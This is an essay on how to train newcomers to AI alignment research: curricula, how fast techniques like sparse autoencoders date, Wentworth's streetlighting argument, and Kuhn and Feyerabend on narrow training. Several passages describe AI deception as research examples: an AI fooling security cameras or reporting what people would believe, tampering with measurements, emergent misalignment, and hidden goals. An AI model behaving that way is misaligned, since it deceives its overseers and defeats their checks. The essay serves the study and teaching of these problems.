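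In the comments on *How educational courses help build fields*, someone who wanted to start a course on conceptual alignment called BlueDot's decision to drop agent foundations reasonable. The commenter thought the subject was less urgent if powerful AI is coming soon, and that many beginners would spend the week wondering why they were studying it. Yet in 2023 Reynolds's group chose agent foundations over governance, against Reynolds's preference. One group proves little, but an optional week let interested students try the subject without requiring it of everyone.

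Student feedback doesn't clearly favour either approach. In Jones's survey of the March 2024 course, 6% of responses asked for more technical content, and many participants said they most enjoyed the sessions on oversight and interpretability because of their technical depth. Some participants from less technical backgrounds found the interpretability readings difficult. Jones also noticed that discussions went better when students tried to improve a proposal than when they only criticised it. BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* (2024) gives students four minutes to think of ways to extend debate, then eight minutes with a partner to work out how to test their ideas and why they might fail. This exercise adds a little open-ended research to a unit about techniques, and other teachers could easily copy it.

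### How quickly do techniques date?

The usual objection to teaching current techniques is that they will soon be obsolete. Sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool in Nanda's guide, are the obvious test case.

At any point in its work, a language model's activity is a long list of numbers, *x*. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions, *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, and tries to rebuild *x* by adding up a few of them, each with a strength *f*ᵢ of zero or more. In a standard version, training minimises

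‖*x* − Σ*f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ‖² + λΣ*f*ᵢ

The first term measures how much information the reconstruction loses, and the second penalizes using many directions or using them strongly. Researchers hope that directions which matter rarely but strongly will correspond to concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. But neither term measures whether a person can interpret a direction.

Nanda gave an example of how this goes wrong in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Suppose a model represents both "this word starts with E" and "this word is *elephant*". On the word "elephant", the autoencoder would have to use two directions and be penalized for both. It can reduce the penalty by storing the first fact inside the elephant direction, which leaves another direction that means something like "starts with E, but isn't *elephant*". Researchers call this feature absorption, and later designs have reduced it.

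Sparse autoencoders became popular after two papers in 2023 and, according to Nanda, were a craze for most of 2024. BlueDot's students spent seven minutes of the March 2024 interpretability session browsing features that researchers had found with them, and Jones reported that most students enjoyed this and the course's other new activities. A year later, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders were worse than linear probes, a much simpler technique, at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The tests included kinds of prompt that were absent from the training data. The team made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

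*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found much the same. Autoencoders looked promising for jobs like spotting poor-quality data, but simple methods could achieve similar results. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers admit that promising results repeatedly misled them until they looked hard for a strong method to compare against. The two negative results are not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

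It would be wrong to tell students that the technique failed. Nanda said people had misread the DeepMind post this way, and that autoencoders are a fairly useful tool that had received too much of the field's attention. They work best when researchers don't know what they are looking for. In one experiment, several teams tried to discover a model's hidden goal, and a team with autoencoders won easily. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still calls them a valuable tool.

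A student who spent 2024 learning to train better autoencoders therefore acquired a specialised skill just before demand for it fell, while one who only learned to use them, as Nanda advises in his guide, has a tool that still works for some jobs. Linear probes, which beat autoencoders at detecting harmful prompts, are much older than mechanistic interpretability. So popularity was a poor guide to how long a method would remain worth teaching, and age might have been a better one.

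ARENA, the bootcamp behind the tutorials in Nanda's guide, shows how a course can cope with this. Its second run began with the fundamentals of neural networks, and its January and February 2026 run still offered them as an optional week before transformers and interpretability. ARENA has since added eight exercise sets that come after the basics. In one, students replicate two papers on linear probes, including one that found a clean separation between true and false statements in a model's activity. Five others form a new chapter on alignment science. ARENA recommends its transformer exercises as preparation for all eight, but students can otherwise take the new sets in any order, so staff can replace one without rewriting the course.

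Other techniques have dated faster than autoencoders. In 2023 BlueDot's core readings on oversight included least-to-most prompting, in which a model splits a question into simpler ones and solves them in turn. According to Reynolds's notes, one model scored 99.7% on a test of following commands with this method, and 16.2% when simply prompted to reason in steps. By 2024 this reading and the course's other prompting paper were optional. The 2023 students had learned how to get better answers from the models of the day, but that knowledge was less durable than an understanding of why splitting up a task might make it easier to supervise.

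### Do open problems last longer?

Some of the problems in Ngo's syllabus are still taught. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), a student group's curriculum, has separate weeks on outer alignment (specifying the right objective) and inner alignment (getting a system to adopt it). Ngo's syllabus introduced both in 2022. By contrast, sparse autoencoders are missing from the curriculum's learning objectives for interpretability, which name attribution graphs, linear probes and natural language autoencoders. Attribution graphs do, however, build on an idea closely related to sparse autoencoders.

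Oversight also remains unsolved. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute calls existing methods inadequate even if no model is trying to deceive anyone. Developers can train models on tasks whose answers they can check, then use them on other tasks and hope the training carries over, but they lack a good training objective for tasks they cannot check.

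However, the questions discussed under these familiar names have changed a good deal. In 2022 Ngo introduced outer alignment with simple environments in which a system exploited a badly written reward. Developers now train language models largely on people's judgements, and the models mostly do what users want. The person planning a conceptual course hoped to discuss whether we should therefore expect outer alignment to be solved by default. A student who knew only Ngo's examples, which raised a different question, would not be ready for that discussion.

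Some problems get less attention because researchers find a way around them. The optional readings in 2023 included Stuart Armstrong's argument that nobody can work out a person's values from behaviour alone, because many combinations of values and biases would produce the same behaviour. Participants could study this problem without believing it had a solution. But it matters less to a company that asks people directly which of two replies they prefer, and BlueDot's lesson on oversight no longer includes the paper.

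People also disagree about which problems to put at the centre. *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* contrasted that course's practical approach with solving "the hard problem" of alignment. The course's creators objected that there are many hard problems. A course built around one central problem can mislead students if half the field doesn't recognise that problem. Ngo tried to prevent this by warning readers of a follow-on curriculum not to assume any consensus about which research directions were useful.

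Many open problems are too vague for students to practise on. Facilitators on BlueDot's March 2024 course often felt that the suggested projects were too ambitious for newcomers, and that this made the projects overrun and may have discouraged some people. A research institute can usefully study how people could supervise a system more capable than they are, but a student can't make much progress on that question in four weeks. Sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model that is more capable than they are at a task and experts check the results, makes part of the question small enough to try. Such exercises depend on the models available, so they need replacing about as often as techniques do.

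BlueDot Impact's 2023 course combined open problems and current techniques well. *Unit 5* taught each method along with the assumption it rests on. Debate relies on true arguments being more persuasive than false ones. Adversarial training, in which people or models search for inputs that make a system misbehave, relies on those people or models being able to produce realistic inputs even for complicated tasks. The further readings described problems with both assumptions and included a project whose researchers explained why it had fallen short of their expectations. Someone who had learned about sparse autoencoders this way, with the assumption that sparse directions are interpretable, would have had much less to unlearn in 2025.

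### Textbooks and a course at Harvard

A textbook is harder to revise than a reading list. Jesse Hoogland and Aaliya Manji, who planned an online textbook on AI safety, warn in its *Preface* that a textbook defines its field, so a bad one could establish the wrong definitions, questions and priorities. They note that this is why textbooks usually arrive well after a field has reached normal science. They thought the risk was worth taking because the forum literature keeps growing and nobody removes the outdated parts. They planned to publish chapters as they were ready, keep revising them, and have other people write much of the text and experts review it. They also cite a successful early textbook, Nielsen and Chuang's *Quantum Computation and Quantum Information*, which came out in 2000, six years after Shor's algorithm.

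That precedent is only partly reassuring. Anyone can check that Shor's algorithm for factoring numbers is correct, so quantum computing had a model solution to teach even while the field was young. Alignment has nothing comparable for its central problem. Dan Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) deals with this partly by borrowing from more established subjects, with chapters on safety engineering, complex systems and collective action problems. This material should go out of date slowly. But it also presents alignment as a risk to manage with the help of many disciplines, and a researcher who sees the core problem as unsolved mathematics would have chosen different material.

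Reading lists can shape a field too. BlueDot's co-founder describes making a curriculum as setting out one's own view of a field's problems, and thinks this is useful even when others disagree, because it gives them something definite to criticise. That view often reflects where the designers work. Google DeepMind's *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM alignment team* explains the alignment problem in its first part and the team's own technical approach in the second. This is a sensible way for a team to introduce its work, but a newcomer who takes only that course will learn only one organisation's approach.

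Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor, had the same difficulty with his course there. He also works part time on alignment at OpenAI and acknowledged the potential conflict of interest. *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (Barak, 2025) describes the course mostly through open questions. Should alignment aim for obedience to instructions, good values or something else? How can anyone define "scheming" precisely? Which safety methods improve as models become more capable, and which get worse? Barak warned students that the class would probably not reach many of the questions on the list.

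Two themes, measurement and scale, gave the course some continuity. For every safety problem and every proposed fix, students would ask whether it gets better or worse as models grow. They can ask the same question about techniques invented after the course began. But in *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, Barak worried that students learn less when classes become too philosophical and leave too little time for hands-on work.

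For the entry assignment, applicants had to replicate a version of a recent experiment on emergent misalignment, in which researchers train a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and find that it also behaves badly in unrelated conversations. Barak supplied the code and offered up to $40 for computing. Applicants could compare their results with a published one, but researchers were still studying why such narrow training has such broad effects.

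## Should conceptual or empirical work come first?

Applicants to Barak's course ran an experiment before their first class. Many researchers would start a newcomer the same way, because experiments on AI models expose mistakes quickly. Others think this can lead people to spend years on problems that don't matter, since an experiment gives results even if it is unrelated to the question that brought them to alignment. They would have newcomers start with conceptual work, to find out what the problem is before measuring anything.

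### Alice, Bob and Carol

The best-known case for putting concepts first is Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), which argued that most alignment researchers were streetlighting, or working on problems because they are tractable when the important ones lie elsewhere. The term comes from an old joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth did not try to prove the claim, which would have taken hundreds of pages, and referred doubters to earlier posts. Most of this post is about how the field got this way.

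The main explanation is selection. Two imaginary computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, each join a fellowship or get a small grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report information it has when the evidence people can see is misleading. For example, an AI guarding a diamond might learn to put a false picture on the security camera, and its owners would want it to report that the diamond is gone. Bob works on debate between AI systems. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob has small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

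To see how strong this effect could be, suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between hard and easy problems, and each year 80% of those on hard problems leave but only 20% of those on easy ones. After two years, 2 people remain on hard problems and 32 on easy ones. Nobody has to be lazy or dishonest for this to happen. Wentworth acknowledges that it would also happen if the easy problems were the right ones, so we can't infer which problems matter from what people in the field work on.

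Wentworth adds a second mechanism, "flinching away", to explain why individuals drift towards easy problems even before anyone rewards them for it. In his example, Carol, who is also interested in eliciting latent knowledge, notices that if an AI can tamper with the sensors, people may never see the failure, so they can't fix it by trial and error or train against it. She briefly wonders whether the problem can be tackled without trusting the sensors at all. In Wentworth's view, this is the first time she has thought about the real problem. She sees nowhere to begin, so within seconds she turns back to something easier. Later she may justify this by adding an assumption that makes the problem simpler, or by saying that her work is only for near-term AI, which will then solve the rest. Most often she just doesn't think about it, because the people around her act as if her work is useful.

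According to Wentworth, some people don't flinch because they can see how to start on the problem, as physicists often can. Wentworth thinks the work takes roughly the ability and knowledge of a physics postdoc, although the degree itself doesn't matter and Wentworth has only an undergraduate one. The field has instead recruited mostly through university effective altruism clubs, whose members are fairly typical science and engineering students. Wentworth has tried training such people and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. In the comments under *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth explained that physicists help mainly because they know a lot of applied mathematics. The *Study Guide* is broad so that other students can acquire similar tools.

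This argument is hard to use as support for giving newcomers conceptual projects in their first months. Alice started with a conceptual problem and left the field's technical work because of it. If Wentworth is right, an unprepared student who begins with the hardest questions will usually quit or shy away from them, and the long period of study should come first.

### Is it wrong to look where the light is?

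In LessWrong's review of older posts, one reviewer scored this one −4. The reviewer objected mainly that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation, because tractability is a good reason to work on a problem. The reviewer granted that companies have incentives to believe alignment is easy, but read most of the post as a complaint that the average researcher doesn't share Wentworth's taste for physics-like theory. The reviewer also said that Wentworth had made mistakes anyone could check, including about the technical background of MATS participants. If those participants are better trained than Wentworth supposed, a lack of skill explains less of their choice of problems.

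Another reviewer found the post's "flinching away" model and its criticism of recruitment insightful, and gave it +4. The reviewer withheld the top score of 9 because Wentworth treats alignment as one big problem that everyone should face directly. The reviewer thought people with well-developed curiosity and taste can do great alignment work by trying to understand AI systems deeply, even if they aren't trying to solve the problem at all. A teacher who agreed would worry less about a student who spends a year studying an odd behaviour in a small model, provided the student is trying to understand it.

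Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, pointed out that most work in many fields is bad, often predictably, and that a few people do good work anyway. Gao also compared Wentworth to the language researchers who insisted that neural networks learned only surface patterns and so had made no progress on real understanding. That position became harder to hold as the networks improved. When GPT-2 came out, nobody could be sure whether a model that wrote amusing articles about unicorns was a first step towards general intelligence or a dead end. Many academics disliked it, and almost nobody noticed the scaling laws paper when it was published.

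Wentworth replied that the problem was that bad work spread best, not that there was so much of it. Wentworth proposed judging research by whether it will still be relevant after people have solved the rest of the problem in ways nobody can predict now. Gao thought interpretability might pass this test, and Wentworth largely agreed, saying that it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it seems to have. This is a large concession, because most interpretability research consists of experiments on models. The post also denies that only theorists make headway. Wentworth objects to work that won't generalise, and a student can produce such work as easily by writing proofs as by running experiments.

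Another commenter objected to the story of Alice and Bob, suggesting that Alice may have given up too soon. The commenter argued that nobody has proved that eliciting latent knowledge is impossible or that debate can't help, and that people often decide step-by-step improvement is hopeless because they stopped at the first obstacle.

It is hard to find out how often researchers flinch. One person in the discussion thought about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked good in terms of the big problem, and noted that researchers usually get credit for describing an important new difficulty. Another had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety over two years and said the vast majority did comfortable, tractable things. The two may know different researchers, since the 90% estimate referred to established organisations such as Redwood Research and METR. Wentworth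 found that when people heard why their direction couldn't solve alignment, they usually accepted the point but said the work was still valuable as part of some larger solution. That could be rationalisation or it could be true. A student who makes the same argument can at least try to say what the rest of the solution would be.

Readers also disagreed about whether a physicist's training is the right preparation for conceptual work. One thought it mattered more to be able to invent concepts, notice one's own confusion and stay confused for a long time. Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein both went years without publishable results on their main questions. Another reader pointed out that if good work shows no results for years, funders can't tell whom to support. It is also hard to tell during a three-month programme who is doing good work.

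### Ngo's retrospective

Richard Ngo, who wrote BlueDot's original curriculum, made a broader version of Wentworth's complaint in a 2026 retrospective of the field. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply on LessWrong, describes the retrospective as an attempt to show that a significant part of the alignment community made potentially fatal strategic errors but can still correct them.

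Ngo thinks science advances most when new concepts together replace an older way of seeing a subject, whether those concepts come from experiment, mathematics or philosophy. Alignment researchers want to influence an event unlike anything before it, so they need knowledge that generalises as far as Newton's mechanics did, and incremental improvements to existing systems don't provide that. Ngo regards only agent foundations as consistently aiming for such knowledge, though parts of interpretability might lead to it. In a second post, *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that practical alignment research also helped the three leading companies advance AI capabilities. If so, training newcomers on current models not only takes time but also risks advancing capabilities further.

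Funding may have pushed the field in the same direction. According to Ngo, Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and $3.75 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had developed agent foundations. A grant-maker there said one reason for keeping MIRI small was that its work had little support among AI researchers. But MIRI itself also put people off its approach. A researcher it once supported commented on Wentworth's post that when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that anything resembling its approach was hopeless. The researcher also faulted MIRI for paying too little attention to earlier work in other fields.

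Ngo now works on agent foundations and admits that this could look like self-promotion. Ngo dismissed the subject during five years that included jobs in research engineering, forecasting and governance, then took it up about two years before writing the retrospective, without a strong background in mathematics. One career is weak evidence, but it suggests that people who start with practical work can move to conceptual work later, and that Wentworth's years of technical study may not be the only way to prepare.

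Some of Ngo's examples show theorists streetlighting too. For a long time, nearly all reinforcement learning theory dealt with problems small enough to list every situation in a table, because it was easier to prove things about them. Rif Saurous, a graduate student in an MIT machine-learning lab from 1997 to 2002, recalled in a note to Ngo how his group had dismissed neural networks. Yann LeCun would visit and show impressive results, but the students couldn't get their own networks to train. They turned to methods that had better theory and were easier to train, and took each advantage as confirmation of the other. They also believed that a model which fitted its data perfectly would swing wildly between the data points. This is true when the data has few dimensions but can be false when it has many. They learned how wrong they had been about the field's direction only after experiments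 with much larger networks.

Not everyone who works on agent foundations shares Ngo's hopes for it. One early contributor, whom a paper on cooperation between programs credits with its main result, replied that the subject has little connection to aligning the systems companies are building now. This contributor works on it because it is "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy".

There is another reason to start at least some people on theory soon. *A note about differential technological development* points out that many people can observe the behaviour of current models at the same time, whereas conceptual work may have to happen in sequence. In the worst case, nobody can finish a framework until a new generation of researchers has grown up with the half-finished version. Adding people therefore speeds up observation much more than theory. This is a good reason for the field to keep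 a supply of theorists, but it doesn't determine what an individual student should do first, and it is weaker if there isn't time to complete the sequence.

### How to start with the hard part

The most detailed advice for people who want to start with conceptual work comes from tsvibt's November 2025 post, *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core*. Its author spent about a decade on the hardest parts of alignment and mentored others who tried to work on them. The post gives no evidence for its advice, as tsvibt acknowledges at the start, and tsvibt doesn't know how well the mentoring worked.

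Builder/Breaker is the exercise tsvibt recommends most strongly. A builder proposes a way to make a useful and safe AI, a breaker describes a situation in which it would fail, and the builder tries again. In the diamond example, a builder might propose more cameras, and the breaker would answer that a capable AI could fool all of them. The builder might then train the AI to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?", using people's answers as the standard. The breaker would point out that people judge by the camera picture, so the AI could score perfectly by learning to say what a person would believe from the picture. The exercise teaches a student in an afternoon, rather than a few months, why the obvious fixes don't work.

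According to tsvibt, beginners should practice breaking complete proposals rather than components, because someone who designs only one component can leave the hard part in another that nobody is examining. Beginners should break about five proposals, do something else for a while, and then break some more, including published ones. After each failure, they should guess at a broad conclusion, such as "no proposal can work unless it does X", and then try to refute it.

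The advice on reading is harder to follow. Newcomers should study what experienced researchers have learned but defer to them as little as possible, especially on background assumptions. They should also avoid easy doubts, such as asking "alignment to what?" as a way of not listening to an explanation. But beginners have little idea which assumptions are doubtful. tsvibt suggests that mentors of very motivated students keep their advice abstract to leave room for new ways of thinking, as a climbing coach might suggest trying more varied methods without saying where to put a foot. Evidence from other subjects suggests that most novices need more guidance than this.

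The post acknowledges that the important problems tend to attract less funding and fewer mentors and collaborators, so it says people should keep a way out and needn't feel bad about choosing other work. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, tsvibt said that the field as it stood in 2024 would eventually solve the real problems through many people working outwards from tractable ones, but that this would take too long. So part of this dispute is about how much time remains, not how science works.

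### The case for experiments

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that alignment will advance as deep learning did, where nearly all progress came from experiments, often with crude tricks. It is therefore sceptical of attempts to solve the problem mainly by mathematics, such as Paul Christiano's work on heuristic arguments. The history is relevant, but the comparison is a little one-sided because alignment researchers mostly lack the benchmarks that deep learning researchers used to tell whether a trick had worked.

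Some technologies came before the theory that explains them. One of Ngo's commenters cited steam engines, which were in use for more than a century before thermodynamics and gave scientists something to measure. Another replied that James Watt's friend Joseph Black had already discovered latent heat, which helped Watt design a better engine. Black, however, was an experimenter. This history shows that theory and machinery developed together, but it gives little support to either side of the argument about newcomers.

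The more direct reason to start with experiments is that people reason badly when nothing corrects them. In a comment on Wentworth's post, a critic quoted Connor Leahy, an AI safety researcher, as saying that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. The critic thought this was the central difficulty of agent foundations, where a person can produce a lot of attractive mathematics without any sign of whether it will ever be useful. In *Touch reality as soon as possible* (2023), Lawrence Chan advises testing ideas on real models early instead of planning or theorising for a long time. The full title limits this advice to machine-learning research, where a test is usually available. For example, a student who believes that a model stores some fact in one place can disable that place and see whether the model still recalls the fact, but there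 may be no comparable test for a new definition of "goal".

*Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (Wentworth, 2022) gives one of the best arguments against leaving newcomers alone with theory. Wentworth considers the proposal that funders support nearly everyone who wants to try alignment research, as venture capitalists back many start-ups in the hope of a few big successes. This works only if the bets are fairly independent, and newcomers' ideas aren't. Suppose each idea has a 2% chance of being fruitful. If 100 newcomers have 100 independent ideas, the chance that at least one is fruitful is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If they have only five ideas between them, the chance is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%.

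Experiments wouldn't prevent all of this repetition. Many of a beginner's first ideas are about AI systems that don't exist yet, such as a plan to keep a superintelligence in a sealed computer, and containing a small model shows very little about whether that plan would work. An experienced person can explain what is wrong with it in ten minutes. The main danger for beginners doing conceptual work is therefore isolation. It is less of a danger for those doing empirical work, because experiments can reveal some of their mistakes, though results can also mislead, as early ones on sparse autoencoders did.

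### Refine, PIBBSS and Iliad

A few organisers have tried to give conceptual researchers the support that Alice lacked. Adam Shimi started Refine in 2022 at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. It paid aspiring independent researchers for three months, about as long as Alice had, to look for new conceptual directions and develop them far enough to win funding. Shimi closed it after one cohort and wrote afterwards that it had not achieved its main aim of producing independent researchers with new agendas.

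PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) began its summer fellowship the same year, but takes people who already have research training in subjects such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, economics or law. It pairs them with mentors from alignment, and later added longer positions for affiliates. One affiliate, Adam Shai, had trained in neuroscience. He worked with the physicist Paul Riechers and others on *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), one of the better-known results from such a programme.

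PIBBSS looks more successful than Refine, as Wentworth would predict, since its fellows arrive with years of technical study. But the programmes also differed in size, length and mentoring, and PIBBSS has had many more chances to produce something notable. Neither assigned people at random to conceptual or empirical work.

Wentworth cited the theorists at Iliad's 2024 conference as people who saw ways into the core problems and were making progress on them, and wanted them to form a community mostly separate from the existing field. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise the conference, was flattered but uneasy about its role in Wentworth's argument. Gietelink Oldenziel found plenty to criticise in mainstream research but thought it silly to dismiss all of it, and called sparse autoencoders exciting and research on debate vitally important.

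Venues like these fill a gap. A physics PhD student commented under Wentworth's post that they wanted to help with alignment but had no concrete ideas, and would happily work as an underpaid assistant to someone with grand theoretical ambitions. Their only lead was MATS, which they feared would steer them into streetlighting. A person like this mainly needs a supervisor, which another mathematics course or more coding tutorials would not provide.

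### Predictions before experiments

Conceptual and empirical beginners tend to go wrong in opposite ways. *The Shortest Path Between Scylla and Charybdis* describes how research can be too concrete for its findings to carry over to advanced AI in time, or too abstract to connect with practice in time. What people consider too concrete or too abstract depends on what they expect advanced AI to be like. Wentworth makes a similar point about temperament in *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*. Some people stay abstract and never make their ideas definite enough to use, while others choose a convenient definition too early. The two groups need different advice. Someone who has written many definitions probably needs to run an experiment, while someone who has made many plots probably needs to spend a week asking what they mean.

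The paper by Shai, Riechers and colleagues is a good model of how to combine the two. They began with a theory of what an ideal predictor has to keep track of. Suppose a process with three hidden states produces a string of symbols. An observer who can't see the states can still hold beliefs about them, in the form of three probabilities, *b*, that add up to one. After each symbol *x*, the observer updates:

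*b*′ = *b* *T*⁽ˣ⁾ / (*b* *T*⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

Here *T*⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the chances of moving from each state to each other state while producing *x*, and **1** is a column of ones, so the division makes the new probabilities add up to one. Each possible set of beliefs is a point in a triangle. For the process the researchers chose, the points form an intricate fractal, which they could calculate without looking at any neural network. They then trained a small transformer to predict the symbols, looked for a linear map from its internal activity to the triangle, and found the fractal. They knew in advance that a shapeless cloud would count against the theory.

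Few newcomers have a theory this precise, but they can all write down what an experiment could show before they run it. Suppose Bob plans to test whether ordinary people answer more questions correctly after watching two models debate. He might write that a rise in accuracy would show that debate helps these judges on questions whose answers experts already know. He would then notice that debate depends on true arguments still winning when the debaters are far more capable than the judge, and that his experiment wouldn't test this. So he could use debaters of several strengths and see whether the benefit shrinks as the debaters get stronger. This would take him an hour of thought and some extra computing, and he would learn something about Alice's kind of problem as well as his own.

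Alice could work in the other direction by building a small setting in which a model can either do a task or tamper with the measurement of it, and then testing whether a probe of the model's internal activity can tell the two apart. She should first ask someone experienced to play the breaker and explain how the probe could succeed for the wrong reason, such as by detecting a feature of the training examples that is unrelated to tampering. She could then add a control for that before collecting any data.

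## Should a newcomer survey many agendas or go deep in one?

Alice and Bob each began with a single agenda. Surveying the roughly 70 agendas in the *Shallow review* first, at two hours per agenda, would have taken each of them 140 hours, or three and a half weeks of full-time work. In that time, a student could finish at least three of the short projects in Nanda's guide, all within one agenda. The survey would help the student choose an agenda and the projects would teach them to work in one, but a short programme rarely has time to do both well.

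### Kuhn's case for narrow training

In 1959, Kuhn gave a talk called "The Essential Tension" at a conference on identifying creative scientists. He agreed with many people interested in creativity that scientists need divergent thinking, the ability to drop old ideas and go off in new directions. But he argued that they need convergent thinking just as much, and that their education is almost entirely convergent. Science students learn from textbooks instead of original papers and hear little about rival schools. Kuhn thought this rigid training in one tradition had nevertheless helped produce many of the most important innovations in science.

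Thomas Kuhn argued that people notice a failure only if they know precisely what should have happened. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Mercury's orbit was turning by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicted, a discrepancy that Einstein's theory of gravity later explained. They could detect it only because someone had trusted Newton's theory enough to calculate the pull of all the other planets. An astronomer who had spent the same years sampling several theories would probably have missed it.

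Work that challenges nothing can also matter later. In Lakatos and Musgrave's collection *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), the historian L. Pearce Williams pointed out that spectroscopists between 1870 and 1900 mostly mapped the spectra of the elements more and more precisely, and refuted very little. Kuhn argued, against Lakatos, that the Balmer formula, which describes a pattern in hydrogen's spectrum, later helped Niels Bohr develop his model of the atom.

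Kuhn's point about noticing failures applies to alignment techniques. A student who has trained dozens of sparse autoencoders can often tell whether a strange feature is a discovery or the result of a badly chosen penalty, but one who has only read about them for two hours can't.

### The charge of dogmatism

Karl Popper thought this kind of training did harm. In a 1965 paper that Lakatos and Musgrave included in their collection, he wrote that the normal scientist Kuhn described "has been badly taught", because he has learned a technique without asking for the reason behind it. Popper remembered the physicist and philosopher Philipp Frank complaining in about 1933 about engineering students who only wanted facts they could apply and were uneasy with any theory that was not generally accepted. Popper thought some dogmatism was useful, since people who give in to criticism too easily never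 find out how strong their theory is. But he thought scientists could compare whole frameworks critically at any time, and that supporters of rival theories of matter had done so fruitfully since antiquity.

Paul Feyerabend's objection is more damaging, because it concerns how people notice failures. Feyerabend agreed that researchers should stick to a promising theory even when some evidence contradicts it. The theory may improve, and the evidence may depend on other sciences that are not yet good enough. For example, people couldn't test Copernicus's astronomy without an account of motion on a moving Earth and of what a telescope shows. But a researcher who has learned to tolerate contrary evidence can't abandon the theory just because more contrary evidence arrives. According to Feyerabend, the researcher needs a rival theory that makes the difficulty look worse and offers a way out of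 it.

Feyerabend's example was Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. It conflicts with the second law of thermodynamics if the law is taken to have no exceptions. He argued that physicists could not use the motion to refute the law directly and needed the kinetic theory, which says that heat is the motion of molecules. A student who knew only the older theory of heat could have watched the particles without noticing the conflict.

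The history of sparse autoencoders supports both Kuhn and Feyerabend. Some of the researchers who found the method's weaknesses had worked on it in depth, but they needed a rival method, linear probes, to see those weaknesses clearly.

### Does Kuhn's argument apply to alignment?

Kuhn limited his advice to mature sciences. In his reply to his critics, he described "proto-sciences", such as chemistry and electricity before the mid-eighteenth century and many social sciences in his own day. Their practitioners make claims that others can test, but the fields develop more like philosophy or the arts, with constant criticism and repeated fresh starts. Kuhn thought people in such fields need to work this way, and he called Popper's critical strategy "the very best available" to them. Feyerabend had met social scientists who hoped to make their subject a science by reducing its theories to one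 and keeping students from speculating along other lines. Kuhn replied that they had badly misunderstood him, and that no rule of method could make a field mature.

He gave four conditions for maturity. First, people in the field must make concrete predictions about some range of phenomena. Second, they must succeed consistently for some interesting part of that range. Third, their methods must be rooted in a theory that justifies them, explains their limited success, and suggests how to improve them. Fourth, improving the methods must be hard enough to occupy very talented people. Ptolemy's followers met the second condition because they could always predict a planet's position within known limits of error. Astrologers also made predictions, but with a few exceptions, such as the tides, they couldn't say beforehand which ones would come true.

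Small parts of alignment come close to this, such as the work in which Shai, Riechers and colleagues predicted a fractal inside a transformer. But most techniques don't meet the third condition. Linear probes often detect harmful prompts, but researchers have no theory for predicting when a probe will stop working on a more capable model. Alignment as a whole looks like a proto-science, so "The Essential Tension" doesn't justify teaching one agenda as the tradition everyone must learn.

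The philosopher of science Samuel Schindler defends Kuhn against the charge of dogmatism by arguing that scientists doing normal science have good evidence for the paradigm they commit to. This is a reasonable defence of committing to a paradigm in physics, but a much weaker defence of assigning a beginner to an alignment agenda whose supporters have not yet solved any problem that outsiders care about.

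Kuhn's observation about precise expectations still holds, because a student can acquire them without committing to an agenda. Someone can spend three months on debate, learn exactly how judges behave when one debater is lying, and still think debate will probably fail as a way to supervise more capable systems. The danger comes when people teach a technique together with the belief that it will work.

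Hasok Chang tries to keep the benefits of narrow training without the dogma (*Thomas Kuhn, Normal Science, and Education*, in Wray's collection *Kuhn's The Structure of Scientific Revolutions at 60*, 2024). He argues that modern science can support several paradigms in the same field, with people doing normal science inside each, and that individual scientists can also have a pluralist education. He thinks physics students already get one to a surprising extent. They learn Newton's mechanics, relativity and quantum mechanics, which disagree about basic matters, and they learn which to use for which problem. *Kuhn and Feyerabend on pluralism, education and history*, a talk abstract from the University of Cambridge, adds that a more mature pluralism would encourage productive interaction between different systems of practice.

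A physics student can trust each theory they learn within its limits, because each has been shown to work somewhere. An alignment student would be learning several agendas whose value is unknown, so Chang's answer applies better to how the field is organised than to what any one person studies in their first year.

A team can also divide breadth and depth among its members. *Essential Tensions in Twenty-First-Century Science* (2024), another chapter in Wray's collection, argues that Kuhn had in mind individuals working within isolated disciplines, and that his argument need not hold for today's collaborative, interdisciplinary science. If one member knows interpretability well and another knows control, each can tell the other when a result looks wrong, and they need only enough common knowledge to understand the warning.

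### Ten trainees and two agendas

A student choosing which agenda to join and an organiser deciding how many people each agenda should have may reach different answers, even when they agree on all the evidence. Kitcher (1990) introduced this problem in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* with an imaginary example set in 1787. In the morning, the evidence slightly favours the old theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, by 0.51 to 0.49. At noon, Antoine Lavoisier does an experiment that reverses the figures. If all chemists follow the evidence, they will all soon abandon phlogiston for Lavoisier's chemistry. But because the two theories are so close, anyone responsible for chemistry as a whole would want some people to keep working on each.

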